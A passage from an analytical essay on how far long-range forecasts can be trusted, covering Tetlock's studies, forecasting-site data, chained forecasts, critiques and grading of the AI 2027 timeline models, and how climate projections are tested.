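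They used the *Brier score*, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who knows only how often such events happen, and always answers with that frequency *b*, will average *b*(1 − *b*). This is close to 0 when events are rare, so a forecaster can score well on them without any skill at telling one case from another.

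| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 (12%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in score per year of forecast horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear specialists did well even at long range. Their average score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, still about half of what a constant forecast of 12% would have scored. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other participants. Specialists had no advantage on borders. Both groups scored about 0.15 at 25 years, slightly better than the 0.17 from always forecasting the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

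Accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear weapons, where the specialists had an advantage from the start. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that an early advantage tends to last. This finding is the closest thing to direct support for trusting good short-range forecasters on long-range questions, but it comes from comparing only two subjects.

The short and long scores also overlap, because each question was about whether something would happen at any time within the period. Pakistan's tests in 1998 therefore count in the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. Of the countries in that survey, only Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and both did so within ten years. To be right about the remaining 15 years, the forecasters only had to expect that no other country in the survey would become one.

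The participants worked quickly, at about one country a minute, and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues told them to round any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The topics they forecast are a larger obstacle to applying the results to AI, because Tetlock and colleagues required that fewer than a quarter of cases change over 25 years, while AI task horizons have been doubling several times a year.

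Forecasts from 1997 on another question show how a good record can mislead about rare disasters. Nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody has used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the specialists would have had a worse average score than the others (0.85 against 0.73). Someone who dismisses a catastrophe will usually have the better record until it happens. The two groups' forecasts for 100 years hardly differed (40% and 42%), so even a reader who trusted the specialists completely would learn little from their record about the longer risk.

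### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. For its 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for other long-range forecasts to score, but found he could learn little from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and usually had no baseline for judging whether their forecasts were difficult. Most also had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check.

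Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of at least 400 old forecasts, but the study also had problems. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years.

He also examined a common claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance five years out. He accepted that accuracy declined, but by less than he had assumed. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at longer range. The experts' accuracy was low even at short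 range and fell only slightly over the longer periods.

### When distant forecasts look better

Public forecasting websites have far more data, and at face value, their forecasts seem more accurate when made further ahead. Rethink Priorities published Dillon's analysis of 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists.

| Forecast horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
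| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

This is probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Suppose the short-range questions are about close elections and the long-range ones are about dramatic events that happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies will score 0.25 on the elections and 0.09 on the dramatic events.

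Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this difference in difficulty. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, does this for PredictionBook and for Metaculus, a more formal website. On both, people's forecasts generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Across different questions, the correlation between error and the time until the outcome stayed between −0.05 and 0.05. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the forecasts compared and the curve fitted, so the method can't show how far ahead people can usefully forecast.

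Lessons from one set of questions can also make forecasts on another set worse. On PredictionBook, events happened less often than people expected, especially at longer range. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the data from the more active forecasters. For forecasts one to three years ahead, it was

corrected probability = 0.91 × stated probability − 0.11.

This correction, learnt from general questions, would have lowered the tournament experts' forecast for the MMLU result from 25% to 12%. The experts had already been too cautious about AI, and the correction would have made them more cautious. Dillon himself advised readers not to take the fitted numbers too seriously.

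### Language models as forecasters

Language models don't solve the shortage of long records, even though a researcher can ask one model thousands of questions in a day. A backtest is fair only if the answers became known after the model's training data end. Paleka and colleagues show that this leaves less and less time for testing the leading models. Developers now include data from closer to the release date, and they release new models more often. If a model's data end nine months before the test, the longest forecast it can fairly be tested on is nine months.

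The usable period may be shorter still, because a model's training data can include events after its official cutoff. A version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues still recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. A three-month gap would reduce the nine months in the example to six. If developers began updating models continuously, no test period would remain.

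Researchers can run longer tests on older models. In late 2026, they can give three-year questions to a model whose training data end in 2023. But that model is much weaker than current models, so its score is poor evidence of how well they forecast over three years.

Training is similarly biased towards short-range forecasting. A developer who trains a model on past questions has to prevent it from learning answers that reveal the answers to later questions. Putting the questions in date order helps, but the model then practices short-range forecasting, because it learns to predict each event with knowledge of everything just before it.

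### Replacing one long forecast with a chain

The experts whom Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* rated the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities. One proposal is to break a distant forecast into a chain of steps that people can check along the way. A forecaster gives the probability of each step on the condition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

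*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of two forecasters in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear North Korea by 2007 at 18%. The first gave the state a 20% chance of surviving the next ten years and, if it did, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power. The second put these chances at 90% and 20%. North Korea survived, which the second forecaster had thought 4.5 times as likely as the first had. It also tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, an outcome the first had thought 4.5 times as likely if the state survived. Their overall forecasts were equally good, but judging the steps separately shows that each forecaster was badly wrong about a different one.

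Small errors are much harder to detect, and they accumulate. Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a true probability of 80%, so that the end has a probability of 33%. A forecaster who gives each step 90% will put the end at 59%, and one who gives each step 70% will put it at 17%. On a logarithmic scale the errors simply add:

ln(*P* forecast/*P* true) = sum of ln(*p* forecast/*p* true) over the steps.

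When a forecast multiplies five probabilities, estimating one at 90% instead of 80% adds 0.12 to the natural logarithm of the result. If all five estimates are too high by this much for the same reason, such as general optimism about AI, the errors add up to 0.59, and the final probability is 1.8 times too high. If the errors are in random directions, they partly cancel, and their typical total is 0.12 × √5, which changes the final probability by a factor of about 1.3.

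Checking the steps as they come due does little to correct this. The first step is only 1.125 times as likely to happen under the 90% forecast as under the correct 80% forecast. If all five steps happen, the likelihood ratio is still only 1.8, and it favours the wrong forecaster.

The simplest chain repeats one period. If an event has the same probability *f* in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once is

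1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 22% over 25 years and 63% over 100. Tetlock and colleagues used this compounding formula to predict each participant's 10-year and 25-year answers from their five-year answer. The predictions missed by eight percentage points on average. Participants whose five-year answer was 10% or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods, so calculating the long forecast from the short one could correct a common mistake. It could also magnify rounding errors. A participant who thought the five-year risk was 4% had to round it to zero, and the formula then gives zero for 25 years instead of 18%.

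Testing a long-range forecast with a chain of milestones requires a strong connection between the milestones and the final outcome. Dillon observes that using milestones replaces the original question with the question of which milestones predict the outcome and how well. A Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They looked for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20, so people can agree on what will happen by 2030 and still disagree almost completely about 2100.

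In another kind of chain, forecasters predict later forecasts. A panel in 2026 would predict what probability a panel in 2028 will give to AGI by 2050, the 2028 panel would predict the 2030 panel's answer, and so on. Each prediction can be checked within two years, so the organisers can reward accuracy promptly. In principle, this gives the same forecast as asking a panel about AGI directly. A panel that expects two more years of evidence to make it more confident should be more confident already, so its probability should equal the average of the probabilities it thinks the next panel might give.

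In such a chain, only the last panel predicts the event itself. If every panel says 40% when the evidence supports 70%, each will predict the next panel's answer perfectly, and the mistake will not show up in more than 20 years of excellent scores. Small biases can also accumulate. The chain from 2026 to 2050 has 12 two-year links, and if the forecast at each link is two percentage points too high, the 2026 forecast will be 24 points too high. If news typically moves a panel's answer by five points in two years, the average difference across the 11 pairs of successive panels has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point bias would be hard to tell from chance.

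## Testing rival long-range AI scenarios on their early years

A milestone can help test a long-range forecast against its rivals only if the forecasters give that milestone different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to automate programming by 2028 and another by 2045, but both give a 90% chance that AI will reach a certain benchmark score next year. Whether or not AI reaches that score, the result won't favor either forecast.

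A result changes the odds between two forecasts in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Someone who gives a fast scenario a 25% chance and a slow one 75% has odds of 1 to 3 on the fast one. If a result was four times as probable under the fast scenario as under the slow one, the odds become 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. If the result was only 1.1 times as probable, the chance rises from 25% to 27%.

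### When a result can separate two forecasts

Suppose two forecasters predict the logarithm of a task horizon on some future date, measured in doublings. Both forecasts are normal distributions with standard deviation *s*, one centred on μ and the other on μ + *d*. If the outcome is *x*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecast is

ln LR = [(*x* − μ − *d*)² − (*x* − μ)²] / 2*s*² = [*d*² − 2*d*(*x* − μ)] / 2*s*².

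If the first forecast is right, *x* averages μ, so the last term averages zero and the expected log ratio is *d*²/(2*s*²). If the second forecast is right, the result favours it by the same amount on average.

After one year, the two forecasts' central estimates might be half a doubling apart, with a spread of one doubling. The expected log likelihood ratio is then 0.125, so a typical likelihood ratio is e^0.125, or about 1.1. After three years, the central estimates might be three doublings apart. In a random walk the spread grows only by a factor of √3, to 1.7 doublings, so the typical ratio is about 4.5. The chance that the outcome fits the wrong forecast better falls from 40% after one year to 19% after three.

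A good date for testing two rival forecasts is the earliest one at which the gap between them is about twice the spread of each, which gives a typical likelihood ratio of about 7. If that date falls after the decision the forecasts are meant to inform, planners have to prepare for both outcomes.

The length of the wait depends on how the forecasts differ. For two steady trends with different known rates, the expected log ratio grows in proportion to time. If one trend accelerates, the gap between the forecasts at first grows roughly with the square of time, and waiting twice as long gives about eight times the expected log ratio. But forecasters who are unsure of their growth rates have to widen their forecasts, and in the long run that spread can grow as fast as the gap.

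Checking more indicators on the same date can replace waiting only if the indicators are independent. Eight independent results, each with an expected log ratio of 0.125, would give a typical combined ratio of 2.7.

### How AI 2027 gets from task horizons to a date

*AI 2027*, the month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is detailed enough to test this way. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

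The forecasts behind the story were less definite. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for a "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good as the best human programmers. The median forecasts were October 2027 for a METR researcher, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for the forecasting company FutureSearch. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, the story will be wrong, but Lifland and FutureSearch both gave that outcome more than a 50% chance.

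The simpler of the team's two models starts from an 80% task horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the task horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. The model projects when AI will reach that threshold, with about a 40% chance of exponential growth and a similar chance of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It then moves the date earlier to allow for AI's help with AI research and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. Repeating this with many parameter values produces a range of dates.

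Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and the METR researcher set it at a month and a half, about 80 times shorter. If AI's help with research is ignored, this difference moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one. The table extends both curves from 15 minutes in April 2025 and assumes yearly noise of one doubling.

| Date | Exponential | Superexponential | Gap in doublings | Typical likelihood ratio |
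|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| December 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| October 2027 | 25 hours | 344 hours | 3.8 | 17 |

A measurement in early 2026 could hardly distinguish the curves, and by the time later measurements could, the events in the scenario would be nearly over.

### A critique of the model's fit to the past

Because there was so little new data, critics tested the model against old data. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the code and found that the central superexponential curve, once it included AI's help with research, did not match METR's historical measurements. The "exponential" curve, which also accelerated because of that help, matched them only loosely.

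titotal, a computational physicist, also ran the research speedup backwards. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The superexponential curve had another odd property. It reached infinity on a date that depended only on the doubling time and the 10% reduction, so starting from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would not have moved that date.

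In the write-up of its preferred model, the team fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, to estimate when AI would match the best human score, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A well-known graph of the forecast did not come from either forecasting model. The graph left out the two earliest AI models, and its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%.

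Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, promised corrections and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He defended the use of judgement because there was almost no data on many of the factors that could matter most, such as AI automating AI research. He argued that a fitted ceiling of 0.5 on RE-Bench made no sense when existing solutions already scored 1.0. He still considered the model the least bad one available. A revised version gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

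*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places. A forecaster can reasonably expect the future to differ from the past. But the research speedup was supposed to be operating already, so it was fair to test it by running it backwards against past data, and it failed. This failure did not show that the forecast date was wrong. The six curves titotal drew, each defensible with some argument about which data to ignore, put superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never.

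### What the December 2025 model changed

The team replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still uses METR's task horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding, but it ties their growth to *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in software. The horizons' growth can therefore slow if companies add chips or researchers more slowly, and speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

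With Lifland's median parameters, and with superexponential growth in both versions, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for task horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
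| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from eight months of new measurements, which showed the 80% task horizon growing more slowly than expected. The rest came mainly from changes to the model and its assumptions. The old version did not account for research ideas tending to become harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way.

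Kokotajlo also said in advance that AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026 would move his forecast to earlier dates, and that growth of no more than twofold would move it to later ones. Setting these thresholds beforehand is more useful than interpreting the figures afterwards, although he did not give the probabilities needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### The authors' own grading

The AI Futures Project published its first assessment of the AI 2027 scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. It estimated that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

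A *pace ratio* is actual progress divided by predicted progress over the same period, or the time predicted for a change divided by the time it took. *AI 2027* predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so a simple calculation gives a pace ratio of one-third. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which required a 13-point rise from 72%. The best score rose by only 2.5 points, which gives a pace ratio of 19%.

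Combining such ratios requires a choice of weights. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project sensibly preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want one topic to dominate. This choice also made the scenario look worse. But AI Futures Project was scoring its own scenario, and it made all of these decisions itself, including how to score the less exact predictions.

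A ratio can also depend on which curve counts as the forecast. The 80% task horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, after an adjustment for METR's new task set, which put progress roughly on schedule. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the public graph, which contained an error, so progress looked about a third slower than forecast to anyone relying on that graph.

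Revising the estimated starting point can have a similar effect. After the scenario was published, a METR trial found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The scenario's team concluded that it had overestimated *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up software work, in early 2025. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.1 to 1.3, but the true figures were 1.0 and 1.1. Measured from the original starting point of 1.1, there would have been no progress, although uplift had grown from 1.0. A team member explained on the blog Second Thoughts that a pace of only 17% for uplift came mostly from such a change in the estimated level.

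In July, the team added a note that the overall figure was closer to 75%. The next month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, and had started estimating uplift separately for public and internal AI. The rise from 65% is therefore not a reliable measure of faster progress, especially since the dropped predictions included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified.

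To turn a pace ratio into a date, the team stretches the scenario's timeline:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full coding automation 1.75 years later, around the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.33 years and happen in mid-2027. At 60% it would happen in early 2028, and at 90% in spring 2027.

This assumes that events will follow the same path at a constant fraction of the predicted speed. But the scenario depends on AI research accelerating sharply in 2027, and the pace during 2025 cannot show whether that will happen. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In February, it projected that the progression from coding automation to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029 without allowing for that slowdown, and between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after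 allowing for it.

### Which results favour a fast scenario

Many of the correct predictions in *AI 2027* could also have appeared in a much slower scenario. It predicted personal-assistant agents that could order food but struggled to find users, and coding agents that were impressive but unreliable. Both descriptions fit 2025 well, but someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 could have written them too, so the likelihood ratio between the fast and slow scenarios is close to 1 for these predictions.

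Revenue provided better evidence. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Participants in a separate survey underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half, according to the February grading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that survey as a way to track something like the AI 2027 worldview. Revenue therefore favours *AI 2027* over forecasts of slower commercial growth, but it does not show that AI can run a research programme. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% by the end of 2025, above the actual 81%, so the scenario's error on that benchmark was common.

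The reported task horizon of about a working week in November 2026 can be roughly compared with extrapolations from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025. METR's original doubling time of 207 days gives about 13 hours. The 4.5-month doubling time in the AI 2027 model gives 34 hours on the exponential curve and 68 on the superexponential one. These are 50% task horizons, so the comparison applies the AI 2027 model's growth rates to a different success rate from the one it uses.

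| Comparison | Noise of 1 doubling a year | Noise of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-month exponential over 207-day exponential | 2.3 | 30 |
| 4.5-month exponential over superexponential | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The result favours the faster growth rate, but how strongly depends on the amount of noise. It barely distinguishes steady growth from acceleration, even though whether growth accelerates makes a larger difference by 2030 than the initial growth rate does. Because the figure is second-hand and comes from a different task set, even these ratios probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

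METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic is more direct evidence. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speedup was due to AI, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, this speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario differs from a forecast that extends a steady trend because in it AI speeds up AI research, so this result should count for more than another benchmark score.

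It is also much less certain than a benchmark score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speedup under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. With a total speedup of 1.1 and the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by only 8%. The report also says that the public version of METR's findings omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute.

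Naam, however, found that the task horizon for 80% success on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and the two companies may differ. Still, if AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress across the industry, we would expect some effect on work like this.

### When the forecast changes after each result

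The authors have revised their dates several times, in both directions. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in the original forecast. In December 2025, he gave a median of mid-2032 for the slightly weaker *automated coder*, which could replace a company's programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the automated coder to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would also make a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought this harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

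Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and these revisions are small compared with the width of the full distributions. Lifland's 80% interval in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085. But if an automated coder arrives in 2028, the April 2026 forecast will look excellent and the December 2025 forecast will look less accurate. Scoring each dated version would be fairer than crediting the team with whichever came closest.

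Frequent revision also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In April, the team added Claude Opus 4.6 to the task-horizon data. Kokotajlo also found the model so impressive that he cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The update cited the scenario's 65% pace as further support, although that calculation also included task horizons.

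The August update added two ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on revenue and one on uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a current uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly a lower bound, reaching 19 takes 44 months.

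Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters and all three methods use the same projections of computing power and staff. AI Futures Project acknowledged that subconscious bias might have affected the choice of parameters, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

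The August forecasts were also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition separates technical difficulty from political choice. But if governments or companies slow development and the milestone arrives late, the forecast will not resolve, and someone will have to judge how much of the delay was deliberate.

### Testing a model's parts and its conclusion

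A part of the AI Futures model can pass a test even if the forecast date is wrong. Task horizons might grow exactly as predicted through 2027, but the date also depends on the horizon at which companies stop needing programmers, and measurements at shorter horizons can't establish that threshold. The date could also be right because errors cancelled out, for example if AI sped up research less than expected but automating coding required a shorter horizon than expected.

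Testing a forecast's parts is still useful because it shows what to fix. titotal's backward run exposed a fault in the research speedup years before anyone could score the forecast date, and that part changed the most in the December model. A forecast that gave only a date would have had no parts to test.

There is most room for disagreement about the threshold that has not been tested. If AI reaches an 80% task horizon of a month and a half and leading companies still need their programmers, the lower of the two original thresholds will have proved too low. Testing the ten-year threshold would then require another six doublings of the horizon, which would take about two years at one doubling every four months.

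## Climate projections: why they reach a century ahead, and how they are tested

Climate scientists publish projections for 2100, although nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. If those projections are useful despite this limit, then a poor record over the next year or two might be only weak evidence against a long-range forecast of AI. Whether the same argument applies to AI depends on why climate projections can extend so far ahead and how scientists test them.

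### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of prediction. The first, such as a weather forecast, starts from the present state of the atmosphere and works out what will follow. The second estimates how typical weather, rather than the weather on any particular day, would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air.

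Predictions of the first kind fail quickly because small errors grow. Two states of the atmosphere that no instrument could tell apart develop into completely different weather. In the computer models that Lorenz reviewed, small errors doubled about every three days. If a forecast starts with an error *e*, and picking a realistic state at random would give a typical error *E*, the forecast becomes no better than the random pick after roughly

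3 days · log₂(*E*/*e*).

Measuring the starting state twice as accurately therefore extends the forecast by only three days. Even if the large weather patterns were measured perfectly, motions too small to observe would introduce errors of about one degree and one metre per second within a day or so. An error of one degree takes three doublings, or nine days, to reach eight degrees, and the growth slows as errors approach their limit. Lorenz put the absolute limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

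Predictions of the second kind avoid this problem because they concern averages. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on 15 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Northern Hemisphere will be tilted towards the Sun. Projections of how more carbon dioxide would affect the climate rely on similar reasoning.

Lorenz added three caveats. A statement about doubled carbon dioxide becomes a dated forecast only if someone also predicts when the doubling will happen, and outside influences like this become unpredictable far enough ahead. The atmosphere and oceans might also have more than one stable climate, in which case the new conditions alone wouldn't determine the outcome. Finally, some long forecasts succeed without any insight, such as Lorenz's example that the next ice age won't have begun a century from now, which is almost sure to be right.

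### Why conservation of energy helps

The simplest climate model is an account of heat gained and lost:

*C* · d*T*/d*t* = *F* − λ*T*.

Here *T* is the warming since the start and *F* is the *forcing*, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add per square metre. A warmer Earth radiates more heat to space, and λ is the extra loss per degree of warming. The remaining heat mostly warms the oceans, and *C* is their heat capacity. Warming stops when the gain and the loss are equal, at *T* = *F*/λ.

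Doubling carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.7 watts of heating per square metre. If nothing else changed, the Earth would lose about 3.2 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, so it would warm by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, and clouds change too. If these feedbacks offset a fraction *f* of the extra heat loss, the warming becomes 1.2/(1 − *f*)°C.

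| Feedback fraction *f* | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

The final warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called *climate sensitivity*. A small error in the feedback factor *f* changes the estimated sensitivity far more when *f* is large, so very high sensitivities are hard to rule out. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Much of that uncertainty came from clouds, which are too small for global models to calculate directly. Modellers represent them with approximate formulas, and Lorenz had warned that a formula that fits the data well can fail outside the range of those data.

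The term −λ*T* also keeps random variation from building up. In an unusually hot year, the Earth sends more heat into space, so the extra warmth fades, whereas shocks in a random walk last. Suppose the world warms by 0.02°C a year and single years typically differ from the trend by 0.1°C. After 30 years, the warming is 0.6°C, six times the usual deviation. If every year's deviation lasted, the deviations would typically add up to 0.1 × √30, or 0.55°C, almost as much as the warming. The oceans make some deviations last for years, so the real climate is a little noisier than it would be if every deviation faded within a year.

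The expected warming over five years is only 0.1°C, no larger than the noise. So a 30-year climate projection is easier to score than a five-year one, although the scorer has to wait longer.

### How past projections turned out

A climate projection has the form "if emissions follow this path, temperatures will do that". The path depends on economies and governments, and modellers don't claim to know it, so they usually calculate projections for several paths. In 1988, for example, James Hansen's team at NASA published one projection with fast-growing emissions (scenario A), one that it considered the most plausible (B) and one with drastic cuts (C).

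A projection can therefore be wrong because the model misjudges how temperature responds to emissions or because emissions differ from those assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these two sources of error for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared each projection directly with observed temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

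They then compared the warming *per unit of forcing*, using

implied response = 3.7 · Δ*T*/Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* the change in forcing from human activity. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. Hansen's scenario B shows how the correction works. It projected 54% too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real one. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response was about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty.

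But correcting for forcing didn't raise the average accuracy. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection no better than assuming no change.

| Projection | Skill, temperature over time | Skill, temperature per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
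| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The later projections in the table improved and the two from 1970 got worse. The earliest models assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once, without the delay caused by heat going into the deep ocean, so they responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing grow too slowly and roughly cancelled the first mistake. Uncertainty in estimates of past forcing also widens the error margins, so some of the increase from 10 to 14 may only mean that the second test is easier to pass.

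"No change" is a weak baseline for a warming world. A rule that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat in the 1990s, but easy to beat in the early 1970s, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. The models of that time still projected warming, on physical grounds, and warming followed. This is the best evidence in the study that physics can help predict changes that extrapolation would miss.

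One of the four authors works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, but the team published its data and code. The team left the IPCC's 2007 projections out of the main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to draw useful conclusions from.

*Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist et al., 2025) found that the IPCC's middle projection from the mid-1990s implied almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over the next 30 years. The actual rise was about 9 cm. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so its estimates of the other contributions must have been about 1 cm too high in total. If ice sheets keep melting faster, the ice-sheet error will matter more in the coming decades than it has so far.

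### Models that match the past and still warm too much

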